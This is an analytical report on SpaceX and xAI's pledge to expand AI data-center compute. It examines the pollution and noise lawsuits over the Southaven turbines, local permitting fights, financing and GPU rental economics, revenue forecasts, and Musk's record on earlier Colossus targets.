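The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. They allege that the companies built and ran 27 gas turbines in Southaven between August and December 2025 without the required air permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The facility allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

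Much of the dispute is about whether a trailer-mounted turbine is a vehicle or a power plant. Mississippi's environmental regulator treats the turbines as mobile and exempts them from permits for up to a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which along with Earthjustice represents the NAACP, argues that they are stationary under federal law because they can't move under their own power.

On 30 October, federal judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She rejected the argument that the turbines are "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She also rejected xAI's claims that the NAACP had no right to sue and that the law allowing private groups to enforce the Clean Air Act is unconstitutional, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports. She hasn't decided whether xAI broke the law. But xAI has lost in this court on whether the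 turbines count as mobile, which is largely a legal question, so its defense is a good deal weaker than it was in the spring.

The federal government is on xAI's side. The Justice Department argued that it could end the suit on its own authority. On 19 October Brown let the department join the case but rejected that argument, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls such suits an essential backstop for when regulators don't act. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case and told it that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

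The NAACP's lawsuit over the turbines could damage the pledge more than any other dispute. In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. If a court ordered all the mobile turbines off before the permanent ones or the grid could replace them, SpaceX could lose most of Colossus 2, which holds more than two-thirds of its compute. An order covering only the 27 turbines in the suit would remove about 0.5 gigawatts, a fifth of the site's turbine capacity. SpaceX might manage without that power in winter if it delayed one of the new buildings.

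Such an order is fairly unlikely before the end of the year. The turbines were still supplying the site more than six months after the request, and neither October ruling required SpaceX to switch anything off. A judge would also have to weigh the harm to SpaceX's customers and the government's objections. A fine is more likely. The Clean Air Act allows penalties of more than $100,000 a day for each violation, so if a judge counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be around $3 million a day, which SpaceX could afford for a long time.

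Mississippi's own exemption may be a more immediate problem, because it covers each turbine for only a year. That year has ended, or will end by New Year, for the turbines that arrived between August and December 2025, and it will end next spring for the 19 installed between March and May 2026. Unless the state extends the exemption, SpaceX will have to replace the turbines, move them or get permits for them.

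The permanent turbines would solve most of this. Opponents appealed the permit for all 41, but the state's permit board upheld it after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Each permanent turbine SpaceX starts reduces the harm an order against its mobile turbines could do to the company.

### Noise, homes and local limits

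Southaven residents filed a separate suit in June over noise from the power plant. They want to represent everyone affected, more than 10,000 people by their count, and they say the noise harms their health and their home values, according to NewsRadio 104.9 WBUV's *Mississippi Residents Sue SpaceX, xAI Over Power Plant Noise* (2026). xAI denies all the claims.

MZX has offered to buy nearby houses, provided the owners don't join the suit. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Offers to Buy Southaven Homes Near Turbine Plant* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that a realtor told a resident that the target was 418 homes and that 18 owners had agreed to sell. County records showed five purchases since 9 October. One neighbor, Gavin Foust, said he would refuse because he didn't want to give up his right to sue.

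Buying all 418 homes at the local average of about $180,000 would cost $75 million, roughly the price of 19 GB300 racks. Damages in the suit could be much higher, but paying them would not cause a delay. Only an order limiting when or how loudly the turbines run would affect capacity, and SpaceX could probably comply at least partly by adding walls and silencers.

Mississippi is seeking a $6.1 million penalty over water permits, and the company is cooperating with the regulator to resolve the claim, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). That cooperation makes an order to stop work less likely.

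On 20 October, the day Musk made his pledge, the Memphis city council halted approvals of new data centers for 135 days, after an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie (West Kentucky Star, *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*). Two weeks earlier, a meeting on the subject had led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight at City Hall (Gainor and Reiss, 2026, *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*).

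If the halt began on the day of the vote, it will end in early March 2027. It can't delay Gun Range or Spam, which are in Mississippi, or Minihard, which is already open. It could delay any new building in Memphis by up to four and a half months, nearly as long as SpaceX needs to build one. SpaceX can avoid the delay by building in Mississippi or Texas.

SpaceX would have more trouble if other places followed. One more vote would have closed Memphis to new data centers until 2028, and on 3 November voters across the country "overwhelmingly rejected" data center projects and initiatives, according to Harress. SpaceX needs land, gas and permits for about 10 more gigawatts in one year, so it has little time to persuade a hostile county.

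## Can SpaceX pay for it?

SpaceX has the money for the chips it promised to install by New Year. It can probably afford 200,000 a month in 2027 too, as long as customers keep paying today's very high rents. Reaching 13 gigawatts would be much harder, because it would cost $380 billion to $500 billion in a single year. SpaceX had about $90 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, so it would need rent from GPUs it hasn't installed yet and, most likely, $100 billion or more in new borrowing.

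### The bill for the rest of 2026

At the reported price of $4 million a rack, 200,000 GB300s cost about $11 billion, so three months' worth cost about $33 billion. On the October call, Johnsen forecast capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and turbines) of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026).

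Three full months at the pledged pace would exceed that budget. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt, the buildings, power and cooling for 600,000 GPUs would add $14 billion. SpaceX spent another $2.6 billion on rockets, satellites and ground stations in the second quarter. The total would be around $50 billion.

Two months of installations at the pledged rate would fit Johnsen's range well. Minihard was mostly filled before October, so fourth-quarter spending mainly has to cover the 420,000 GPUs for Gun Range and Spam. Those GPUs would cost $23 billion, the buildings and their equipment would add about $10 billion, and the rest of the company would add $2.6 billion. The total is about $36 billion, near the bottom of the range. The match is partly luck, since SpaceX may have paid for some racks earlier and may now be paying deposits on 2027 equipment.

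The guidance is also good evidence that SpaceX intends to buy the chips. In August, Johnsen told investors to expect spending of about $18 billion in each of the two remaining quarters. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion in the third quarter, and he then roughly doubled his figure for the fourth. SpaceX could buy an extra 280,000 to 370,000 GPUs if it spent the whole increase over the third quarter on GB300 racks.

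Musk had little reason to exaggerate, because investors had punished SpaceX in August for its spending. *SpaceX postQ*, an S&P Global analysis (Patra and Kapadia, 2026), reports that the shares fell 14% after the second-quarter results and that AI spending was 47.5% above analysts' expectations. Melissa Otto, also of S&P Global, told Fortune (2026) that AI spending was "more than double what was expected", which looks like an exaggeration.

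### What 2027 would cost

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion in their SemiAnalysis article *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*. Writing after the August call, they understood Musk to be aiming for 6 to 8 new gigawatts in 2027 and possibly more than 10. They estimated that SpaceX's capital expenditure that year would be $300 billion to $500 billion, about what they expect Amazon's cloud division or Google to spend.

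Other estimates are lower, including Epoch AI's of $38 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX's own past spending works out to about $30 billion per gigawatt. Bavto (2026), of the data-center directory Baxtel, collected yearly and quarterly figures that add up to $42 billion of AI spending between 2023 and June 2026, when SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts. That total leaves out rented equipment such as turbines, and it includes early spending on buildings that opened later.

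The difference between $38 billion and $50 billion per gigawatt could come from the higher price of Vera Rubin racks. If everything except servers and networking costs $12 billion per gigawatt, SemiAnalysis's $50 billion leaves $38 billion for the hardware, or $7 million to $9 million per Rubin rack. That would be around twice the price of a GB300 rack, which is plausible given Rubin's faster chips and extra memory.

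Cape Fear Advisors arrived at a much smaller total for 2027, at least $225 billion, in the *Hyperbole Edition* of its series on SpaceX. Spread over 10 gigawatts, that is $22.5 billion per gigawatt. GB300 racks alone cost nearly $29 billion per gigawatt, so $225 billion can't be the full cost of Musk's target. It is close to what SpaceX would spend by installing 200,000 GPUs a month:

| Added in 2027 | Gigawatts | At $38 billion per GW | At $50 billion per GW |
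|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 GB300s a month | 4.7 | $177 billion | $233 billion |
| 200,000 Rubin GPUs a month | 6.2 to 7.6 | $237 to $288 billion | $312 to $378 billion |
| Enough to go from 3 to 13 GW | 10 | $380 billion | $500 billion |

The $225 billion is separate from an earlier estimate by the same newsletter, Cape Fear Advisors. In May, the newsletter added up the cash commitments in SpaceX's filings and got about $235 billion for the whole company through 2030. Musk's 2027 target would cost considerably more than that in one year.

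Even if SpaceX spent at its budgeted fourth-quarter rate for a full year, the total would be $140 billion to $160 billion, less than half of the $380 billion.

### Cash, profits and debt

SpaceX started the fourth quarter with $51.3 billion in cash, $38.6 billion in short-term securities and $5 billion available under a credit facility, according to EconoTimes. Most of the money came from its June share sale, which raised $85.7 billion after costs, and a bond sale, which raised $25 billion. SpaceX used part of the proceeds to repay a $20 billion loan.

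SpaceX's business has only recently begun to earn a lot of money. According to 金融界, third-quarter revenue was $14.6 billion, up 87% from the second quarter, and operating profit was $2.8 billion. About 85% of that profit came from Starlink and the rest of the connectivity division. The AI division earned $0.4 billion on $7.6 billion of revenue.

Managers prefer to talk about *adjusted EBITDA*, a measure of profit that leaves out interest, tax and the gradual loss of value of chips and buildings. It was $8.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. INDmoney (2026) compares this to counting a factory's income without the cost of building the factory. Adjusted EBITDA can also exceed the cash coming in. SpaceX's operations generated $3.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, less than adjusted EBITDA for the second quarter alone, while capital spending was $28.5 billion.

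The Information compared SpaceX to a young startup because the company burned $16 billion in cash in the second quarter, twice its revenue. The third quarter was better, with cash and securities falling by about $10 billion, from $100 billion to just under $90 billion.

If operations bring in $9 billion again in the fourth quarter and SpaceX spends what Johnsen forecast, it will have roughly $60 billion left at the end of the year. So it can pay for Gun Range and Spam without a new loan. But $60 billion would cover less than two months of the 2027 bill for 13 gigawatts.

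SpaceX had $38 billion of debt on 30 September. Bonds account for $25 billion of it, at an average interest rate of 5.855%. Nearly all the rest appears to come from three deals linked to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, in which SpaceX sold AI equipment and leased it back. Accounting rules treat these deals as loans, so they stay on SpaceX's balance sheet.

The newest loan, which pays for the chips in the Apollo lease, is bigger than all of that. Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) reported that on 20 November, Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to buy Vera Rubin GPUs for SpaceX. Leasing the chips instead of borrowing to buy them is meant to keep the liability off SpaceX's balance sheet, according to Bloomberg's reporting in EconoTimes, but SpaceX still has to make the payments.

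Borrowing against chips is more expensive than borrowing on SpaceX's own credit. In October, Semafor expected lenders to receive about 7.75%, and 8.3% on the lowest-rated part of the debt. At 7.75%, the interest on $44 billion would be $3.4 billion a year. Lenders have good reason to charge more, because GPUs lose value much faster than buildings or pipelines.

Talks about the price had reopened in late October because credit markets were unsettled, but a month later investors wanted more notes than the firms had planned to sell, and the deal grew from $40 billion to $44 billion. SpaceX can therefore raise tens of billions at a time. The full bill for 10 gigawatts would take about nine to eleven deals of this size, so it matters a lot how much of the bill rent can cover.

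### Renting GPUs to rivals

SpaceX's biggest tenants are Anthropic and Google, both of which compete with Grok. Bavto gives the terms of their contracts, and Johnsen announced further deals in August without naming the customers.

| Customer | GPUs | Price | Period | Monthly rent per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 220,000 or more (all of Colossus 1) | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 | About $5,700 |
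| Google | About 110,000 | $920 million a month | October 2026 to June 2029 | About $8,400 |
| Deals signed in early Q3 | Not announced | $6.7 billion in total | Six months from October 2026 | Unknown |

Google pays more per GPU, probably because Colossus 1 consists mostly of older chips.

The first two contracts are worth about $75 billion over their full length, but SpaceX can't count on receiving it. Either side can end the cloud contracts with 90 days' notice, according to The Primer Desk (2026), a research newsletter. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also describe a 90-day cancellation policy in the Anthropic and Google deals. Ninety days of rent from the two companies totals $6.5 billion.

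SpaceX's accounts seem to reflect this. In its second-quarter release, SpaceX (2026) reported a backlog of $47.5 billion for the entire company, including rocket launches and government work. It had announced both contracts by then, so the backlog figure must have left out a large part of their value.

The short notice period helps SpaceX when rents are rising, because it can ask tenants for more or take the GPUs back for Grok. It would be dangerous if rents fell. The Primer Desk points out that SpaceX can't cancel its own capital commitments, so it would have to keep paying for chips after the tenants had left.

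Rental was already the biggest part of the AI business in the second quarter, when new cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the division's $2.6 billion revenue. Advertising, subscriptions and Grok brought in most of the rest, so The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* overstates rental's share when it attributes the division's revenue "almost entirely" to renting out GPUs.

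### How quickly a GPU pays for itself

Johnsen told investors in August that SpaceX was recovering its new spending on compute in less than a year. That would be far faster than at ordinary data centers, whose owners usually wait 10 to 15 years for a stable return, as Bavto notes.

At $4 million per rack, each GB300 GPU costs about $55,600. Google's contracted rent of $8,400 a month per GPU would recover that in just under seven months.

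Johnsen didn't say which costs he was counting, though. Besides the rack, each GB300 needs a building, power and cooling for about 1.94 kilowatts. The result depends even more on the rent. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use $3 per GPU-hour as a conservative market price, while Google pays almost $11.50.

| Costs included | Cost per GPU | Payback at Google's rent | Payback at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
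| Rack only | $55,600 | 7 months | 25 months |
| Rack, building and power, using Epoch AI's $12 billion per GW | $78,900 | 9 months | 36 months |
| Everything, at SemiAnalysis's $50 billion per GW | $97,200 | 12 months | 44 months |

At Google's rent, Johnsen's claim holds up even on the most expensive estimate, if only just. (Google may be renting the 110,000 older GB200s at Colossus 2, since the number matches. GB300s should bring in at least as much.)

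The calculation still leaves out several costs:

- gas, electricity, repairs and staff
- interest, which at 7.75% would take about 6% of Google's rent
- tax
- the months between paying for a building and collecting the first rent

The AI division's results give a rough upper limit on running costs. Its adjusted EBITDA was 66% of revenue in the third quarter. If SpaceX kept only that share of Google's rent, it would need 14 months to recover the cost of the rack, building and power, or 18 months at SemiAnalysis's price. These estimates are too long because the division also pays for developing Grok, which is unrelated to Google's GPUs. The true figure is probably around a year, which is slower than Johnsen's claim suggests but still very fast.

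### Can rent pay for 2027?

SpaceX may not be able to fund its growth from rent, even with a payback time of one year. The chips it installs in December 2027 will earn nothing that year, and those it installs in July will have earned five months of rent by the end of December.

Suppose SpaceX adds 10 gigawatts evenly over the year, pays for each month's chips when it installs them, and rents all of them out from the following month. Ignoring running costs, the shortfall at the end of the year would be:

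| Annual rent per GW | Rent collected in 2027 | Shortfall at $38 billion per GW | Shortfall at $50 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, about Google's rate | $229 billion | $151 billion | $271 billion |
| $30 billion | $138 billion | $243 billion | $363 billion |
| $12 billion, the $3-an-hour rate | $55 billion | $325 billion | $445 billion |

SpaceX could cover about $160 billion of this without further loans. It should have $60 billion of cash left at New Year, and the Apollo deal supplies $44 billion. The existing business could add $60 billion if it reaches $100 billion of annual revenue and keeps the third quarter's margin. Only the smallest shortfall in the table is below $160 billion, and covering it would use nearly all of that money, even with nothing set aside for rockets, satellites or repayments. In the other cases, SpaceX would have to raise between $80 billion and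 $285 billion more.

The monthly pledge is easier to finance. Installing 200,000 Rubin GPUs a month at $38 billion per gigawatt would leave a shortfall of roughly $95 billion to $115 billion at Google's rent, or $150 billion to $185 billion at a rent of $30 billion per gigawatt. Without another loan, SpaceX could cover the smaller shortfall and most of the larger one.

SpaceX has other ways to raise the money. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect Nvidia to help through vendor financing, in which a supplier lets the customer pay later or lends it part of the price. They think this is probably why Musk promised to buy only from Nvidia after SpaceX had looked seriously at Google's and AMD's chips. Their explanation is reasonable, but it is a guess. SpaceX could also sell more shares. Musk said in October that SpaceX and Tesla had set up committees to discuss a merger, which would bring in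 Tesla's cash but would need shareholders' approval.

SpaceX wants to keep its investment-grade credit rating, and Johnsen said in October that he was confident it would. Borrowing $100 billion or more in a year would make the rating harder to keep.

### Will the rents last?

SpaceX depends heavily on Anthropic and Google, which account for about two-thirds of the $3.3 billion a month in its announced contracts. Both have other sources of computing power, and neither wants to help Grok. If they left and SpaceX could rent their 330,000 GPUs to others for only $3 an hour each, its revenue from those GPUs would fall from $2.2 billion a month to about $0.7 billion.

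Musk replies that demand far exceeds supply, so rents should rise. SpaceX's $6.7 billion of six-month deals support his view, and Johnsen said in August that the terms were improving with each agreement.

The tenants can afford it, too. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI or Anthropic can earn more than $100 billion a year from each gigawatt of GB300s by selling access to their models. A tenant paying $50 billion would have half of that left to cover its other costs. The estimate comes from a simulation that their firm sells to clients, and it assumes that customers keep paying current prices for AI models. If the model companies cut their prices to compete, they will also want cheaper GPUs.

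SpaceX can charge so much mainly because it delivers quickly. The same analysts say it can provide large clusters three to five months after a customer signs, which few others can do. They expect Microsoft to rent 3 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt per year, because it needs computing power now and could leave with 90 days' notice.

The same article reports that Microsoft has signed contracts elsewhere for 10 gigawatts, with delivery starting in late 2027 and 2028. SpaceX would be looking for tenants for its last few gigawatts at about the same time. SpaceX's own expansion is also big enough to push rents down. Rents near Google's level look fairly safe for the first half of 2027 but much less so for the second.

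Musk seems to take the rental income seriously. *Sell compute because we can't compete* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that he warned engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offense and that renting them out might be more profitable than developing new AI. Rental income would help SpaceX pay its bills, but the remark is odd given that Musk is also building the world's most powerful training cluster for Grok.

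### Musk's trillion-dollar forecast

In his October remarks, Musk said that SpaceX's annualized run rate could reach $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it overstates contracted revenue when contracts last less than a year. The $6.7 billion of six-month deals add $13.4 billion to the run rate, twice what the customers have agreed to pay.

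The target for December 2026 is an annual revenue run rate of $100 billion, or $8.3 billion in the month. Third-quarter revenue averaged $4.9 billion a month. Google's contract and the six-month deals should add $2 billion a month, and Starlink perhaps another $0.4 billion if it grows as fast as it did last quarter. That would bring the run rate to about $87 billion, so SpaceX needs another $1 billion a month from Grok, Cursor or new tenants. It could well get there, but Musk was too confident in August when he said SpaceX would reach $100 billion "if we basically did nothing".

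In August, analysts expected SpaceX's 2026 revenue to be $45.9 billion, according to Patra and Kapadia. The company had taken in about $27 billion by the end of September, so the forecast implied about $19 billion for the fourth quarter. That averages $6.3 billion a month, slightly below the target.

The best guide to 2027 revenue is Musk's guess in August that Rubin chips would bring in $30 to $50 per watt. Bavto objected that Musk gave no time period, but Musk probably meant per year, because Google's contract works out at about $52 per watt a year for GB300s and Anthropic's at about $44.

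If SpaceX has 13 gigawatts in December 2027 and sets aside 10% for training Grok, as Musk expects, it can earn money from the other 11.7. Starlink and rockets currently add about $28 billion a year. To reach a run rate of $500 billion, SpaceX would have to earn just over $40 per watt on that capacity, which is possible if everything goes right. If it only meets the monthly pledge and finishes with 9 to 10.4 gigawatts, even $50 per watt would leave it slightly short.

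To earn a trillion dollars, SpaceX would need to make $83 per watt, far more than either Google or Anthropic pays. It could earn that much only by selling its own AI about as successfully as OpenAI and Anthropic sell theirs. Musk expects this to some extent, since he said Grok Bot, a new AI assistant, might use most of the company's computing power.

In August, even the analysts most favorable to SpaceX, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, forecast a run rate of $300 billion by the end of 2027, assuming that SpaceX would earn money from only half of its new compute. They used the earlier target of about 10 gigawatts, so they would probably forecast more now, but $1 trillion is more than three times their figure.

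It is also far above what Musk was forecasting at the time. On the August call, eleven weeks earlier, he said that SpaceX's internal projections had annual revenue reaching $1 trillion in 2030, with some chance of 2029. Even with no further growth, a run rate of $1 trillion in December 2027 would mean about that much revenue in 2028, two years earlier than projected.

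## How Musk's earlier compute targets turned out

xAI and SpaceX have reached nearly every size Musk announced for the Colossus sites, but they met the targets for Colossus 2 roughly two to nine months late. Musk also twice announced that a cluster was at full size when it had about a quarter of that capacity. A six-month delay this time would leave SpaceX with about 8 gigawatts at the end of 2027 instead of 13. The record is a weaker guide to whether SpaceX can add 10 gigawatts in one year, because the most it has added in twelve months is 1.1.

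### Promises and results

The results below are estimates by Epoch AI, except in the last row, where the only figure is SpaceX's own.

| Announced | Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A cluster of 100,000 GPUs | Fall 2025 | Complete around 2 September 2024 |
| September 2024 | 200,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 | "A few months" | Complete by 17 February 2025 |
| December 2024 | At least 1 million GPUs | No known date | Equivalent of 1.4 million H100s by June 2026, at two sites |
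| July 2025 | First batch of 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 | To start in "a few weeks" | First 110,000 around 19 October 2025, about 440,000 by June 2026 |
| January 2026 | 1 GW at Colossus 2 | Already reached | 239 MW in January, 946 MW in June |
| January 2026 | 1.5 GW at Colossus 2 | April 2026 | 490 MW in April, 1,246 MW in late October |
| August 2026 | Over 2 GW at all sites | End of 2026 | 1.7 GW on 30 September |

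xAI finished the first Colossus about a year ahead of Musk's target. In May 2024 The Information reported that he had told investors he wanted the 100,000-GPU supercomputer by the fall of 2025.

The widely cited 122 days is the company's figure for how long it took to build its first cluster, and was never a deadline. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a cluster of about 100,000 H100s and 130 megawatts in the shell of an existing factory. Epoch AI dates the start of construction, a new road on the site, to 24 April 2024. The cluster was complete 131 days later, so the company's figure covers nearly the whole job.

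SpaceX's later speed records are less impressive than they sound. The 91-day figure for the first cluster at Colossus 2 excludes months of preparation. SpaceX also says it brought the second cluster online in 64 days, but on 13 January 2026, 86 days after the first cluster started running, Epoch AI estimated that the site still had only the first cluster's capacity. Unless that estimate was too low, SpaceX started the 64-day count well after the first cluster was running.

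On 2 September 2024, Musk promised on X that Colossus 1 would double in "a few months". The doubling took at most five and a half months, which is late only if "a few months" means three or four. Epoch AI's completion date is not fully independent, because Epoch relied partly on what Musk and xAI said about the number of GPUs.

In December 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced a plan to expand Colossus to a million GPUs, but Colossus 1 stopped at about 230,000 and the rest went to Colossus 2. By Musk's figures, the two sites together reached a million GPUs around October 2026. Measured in H100 equivalents, they passed a million between April and June of that year, because the newer chips are much faster. By either measure, xAI and SpaceX reached Musk's goal in less than two years.

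### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

Musk's worst miss concerned capacity he said was already running. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported on 18 January 2026 that he had launched Colossus 2 as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and that it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts by April.

According to satellite estimates, the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling at the time and about 495 megawatts of turbines to supply it, far too little for a gigawatt by any definition Musk might have been using.

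SpaceX later published figures that undercut the claim. In its June filing, SpaceX describes two completed clusters at Colossus 2, of 210 and 220 megawatts, and reaches about 1 gigawatt only by counting both Colossus sites. It still calls xAI the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". A coherent cluster is one whose GPUs can all work on the same training job, but SpaceX reportedly had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

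How late the gigawatt was depends on what one counts:

- **Computers only:** Colossus 2 passed 1 gigawatt between mid-June and late October, five to nine months after Musk's announcement. It had still not reached 1.5 gigawatts in late October, six months after the April deadline.
- **The whole site:** cooling and losses add about 35% at Colossus 2, so it passed 1 gigawatt between early April and mid-June, roughly three to five months late. It passed 1.5 gigawatts between mid-June and late October, two to six months late.

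Musk had done something similar with the first Colossus. On 22 July 2024 he posted that training had begun there with 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the site had the equivalent of 25,000 H100s on 11 August. That time, xAI reached 100,000 within six weeks of his post.

### How the targets changed between August and October

According to SpaceX, Musk and Johnsen both said on the 4 August call that they expected the company to end 2026 with over 2 gigawatts of compute. Musk was vaguer about 2027, saying the total "may, let's say" be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5, which taken literally means more than 7.5.

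Musk called the 20 gigawatts of power and cooling a "tentative target" and immediately added that he didn't think SpaceX would achieve it. He estimated about 15 gigawatts, assuming that perhaps a quarter of the projects would take longer than planned.

Nine days later, Musk had replaced the vague range with a single figure. He told employees that SpaceX was aiming for 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*. In the same talk, he described this as about ten times what the company had done so far. Ten times the 1.4 gigawatts it had in June would be 14, so he was clearly speaking loosely.

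| Target | 4 August | 20 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2026 | Over 2 GW | 2.5 to 3 GW | Rose by up to 1 GW |
| Compute at the end of 2027 | Closer to 10 GW than 5 | At least 13 GW | Rose by 3 GW or more |
| Power and cooling | 20 GW in total by the end of 2027 | 20 GW added in 2027 | Same number, different measure |
| Allowance for late power projects | About 15 GW likely | Difficult but possible, no lower figure reported | Less specific |
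| Chips | A large share of Nvidia's 2027 output | About 200,000 GB300s a month | New measure |

Musk did not lower any of the targets. SpaceX quotes him in August describing projects that "cumulatively come to 20 GW". In October he appears to have described the 20 gigawatts as additional, but that wording comes from unofficial transcripts that Cape Fear Advisors compared.

The planned margin did shrink. In August Musk wanted about twice as much power and cooling as compute. In October he wanted about 1.8 times as much, counting what SpaceX would already have at New Year. That is still plenty if everything arrives, but it leaves less room for late projects.

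The timing of the increase is also odd. SpaceX added 0.3 gigawatts in the third quarter, less than in the second, and Musk then raised his 2027 figure by at least 3 gigawatts, nearly twice everything the company had installed. The results up to then gave no reason to raise the target, but he may have had good reasons that outsiders couldn't see, such as new sites or a firmer promise from Nvidia. The much larger spending forecast for the fourth quarter suggests that he did.

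SpaceX could easily meet the August target for the end of 2026 and miss the October one, since Gun Range alone would take it past 2 gigawatts but probably not to 2.5.

### Size, date or the meaning of "online"

Size has been the smallest problem with Musk's earlier compute targets. The only clear shortfall in size is at Colossus 2, and only if the 1.5-gigawatt target meant power for the computers alone. Gun Range would take the site past that target too.

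The dates for Musk's earlier compute targets slipped by months, but rarely by more than half a year. If SpaceX plans to grow steadily from 3 gigawatts at the start of 2027 to 13 at the end, a three-month delay would leave it with 10.5 gigawatts at the end of the year, a six-month delay with 8, and a nine-month delay with 5.5. These totals would be lower if most of the growth is planned for late in the year, as it probably is.

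The word "online" has caused the most confusion, partly because companies use it for different stages of completion. Some count a site as online when it first draws power, and others when its first cluster starts, according to Epoch AI.

The 13 gigawatts should be harder to exaggerate, because SpaceX's quarterly figure for nameplate compute would soon contradict a claim like January's. That figure would still include racks that are installed but waiting for cooling.

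### Why data centers may differ from cars and rockets

Musk is notorious for missing deadlines. In 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within a year, but Tesla didn't carry its first paying robotaxi passengers until 2025. Also in 2019, he said Starship could reach orbit in less than six months. In August 2026, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell still listed reaching orbit among the company's near-term goals, according to SpaceX.

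Forecasting from those examples would put 13 gigawatts some time in the 2030s, but that would give too little weight to Colossus, where delays lasted months.

The difference arises because self-driving cars and reusable rockets required inventions that nobody knew how to make on schedule, while a data center consists mostly of products that other companies already sell. Money and good logistics can therefore solve most of its problems. Musk goes further, calling data centers a "trivial problem" for rocket engineers and comparing SpaceX to the New York Yankees playing a Little League team (Sataua, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*).

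The boast is only partly right. Rocket engineers may well design better cooling loops and find ways around a late part, but they can't make a county approve a gas pipeline. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which the boast likens to Little League teams, have also been building data centers for much longer than SpaceX has.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues make a more serious case based on Musk's past building speed. They cite the 122 days it took to build Colossus 1, the rapid growth of the Southaven power plant, and Minihard, which they expected to reach 450 to 500 megawatts about five months after its structure began going up in March 2026. They count Minihard as Musk's first data center built entirely from scratch and think he can do better on the next one.

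Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Colossus 1 is credited with reaching 300 megawatts in 122 days, but SpaceX's figure for that cluster is 130 megawatts. The site didn't reach 300 megawatts until some time between February and July 2025, after at least ten months of work. Minihard was also slightly slower than predicted. It was due to open around the start of October, so it took about six or seven months, not five.

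That is still very fast. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between when a data center's roof is finished and when it starts operating, and Minihard went from having half a roof to operating in at most 135 days.

How much capacity SpaceX can add in a year depends as much on how many buildings it can work on at once as on how fast it finishes each one. If each takes six months, opening 10 gigawatts a year means having about 5 gigawatts under construction at all times. The third quarter's pace of 0.3 gigawatts a quarter implies 0.6 gigawatts under construction, so SpaceX would have to build about eight times as much at once.

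Earlier sites also had advantages that will be hard to repeat. The first Colossus, the original building at Colossus 2 and Macroharder all reused existing structures, and there are a limited number of large empty factories and warehouses near a gas supply. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues concede that building more than 10 gigawatts in a year "will be a different story" and that SpaceX will have to search the whole country for land. But they believe it can find enough, and in August they expected about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

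Measuring growth in percentage terms is more favorable to Musk. SpaceX's compute grew 3.5-fold in the year to June 2026 and 2.8-fold in the year to September, from the 0.6 gigawatts that Cape Fear Advisors give for September 2025. At those rates, SpaceX would have 6 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2027. To reach 13, it would have to grow about fivefold a year, faster than in either period and from a much larger base.

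SpaceX has much more money than xAI had when it built the first clusters. In September 2025 xAI still had to raise the money for the GPUs at Colossus 2, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, while SpaceX now has a stock-market listing and tens of billions of dollars in cash. It may therefore be able to grow faster now than it did before. xAI was also early in meeting Musk's only long-range Colossus target with a known deadline, a 100,000-GPU cluster by the fall of 2025. But that cluster needed 130 megawatts in one old factory, while the 2027 target needs 10 gigawatts at sites, many of which SpaceX has not yet named.
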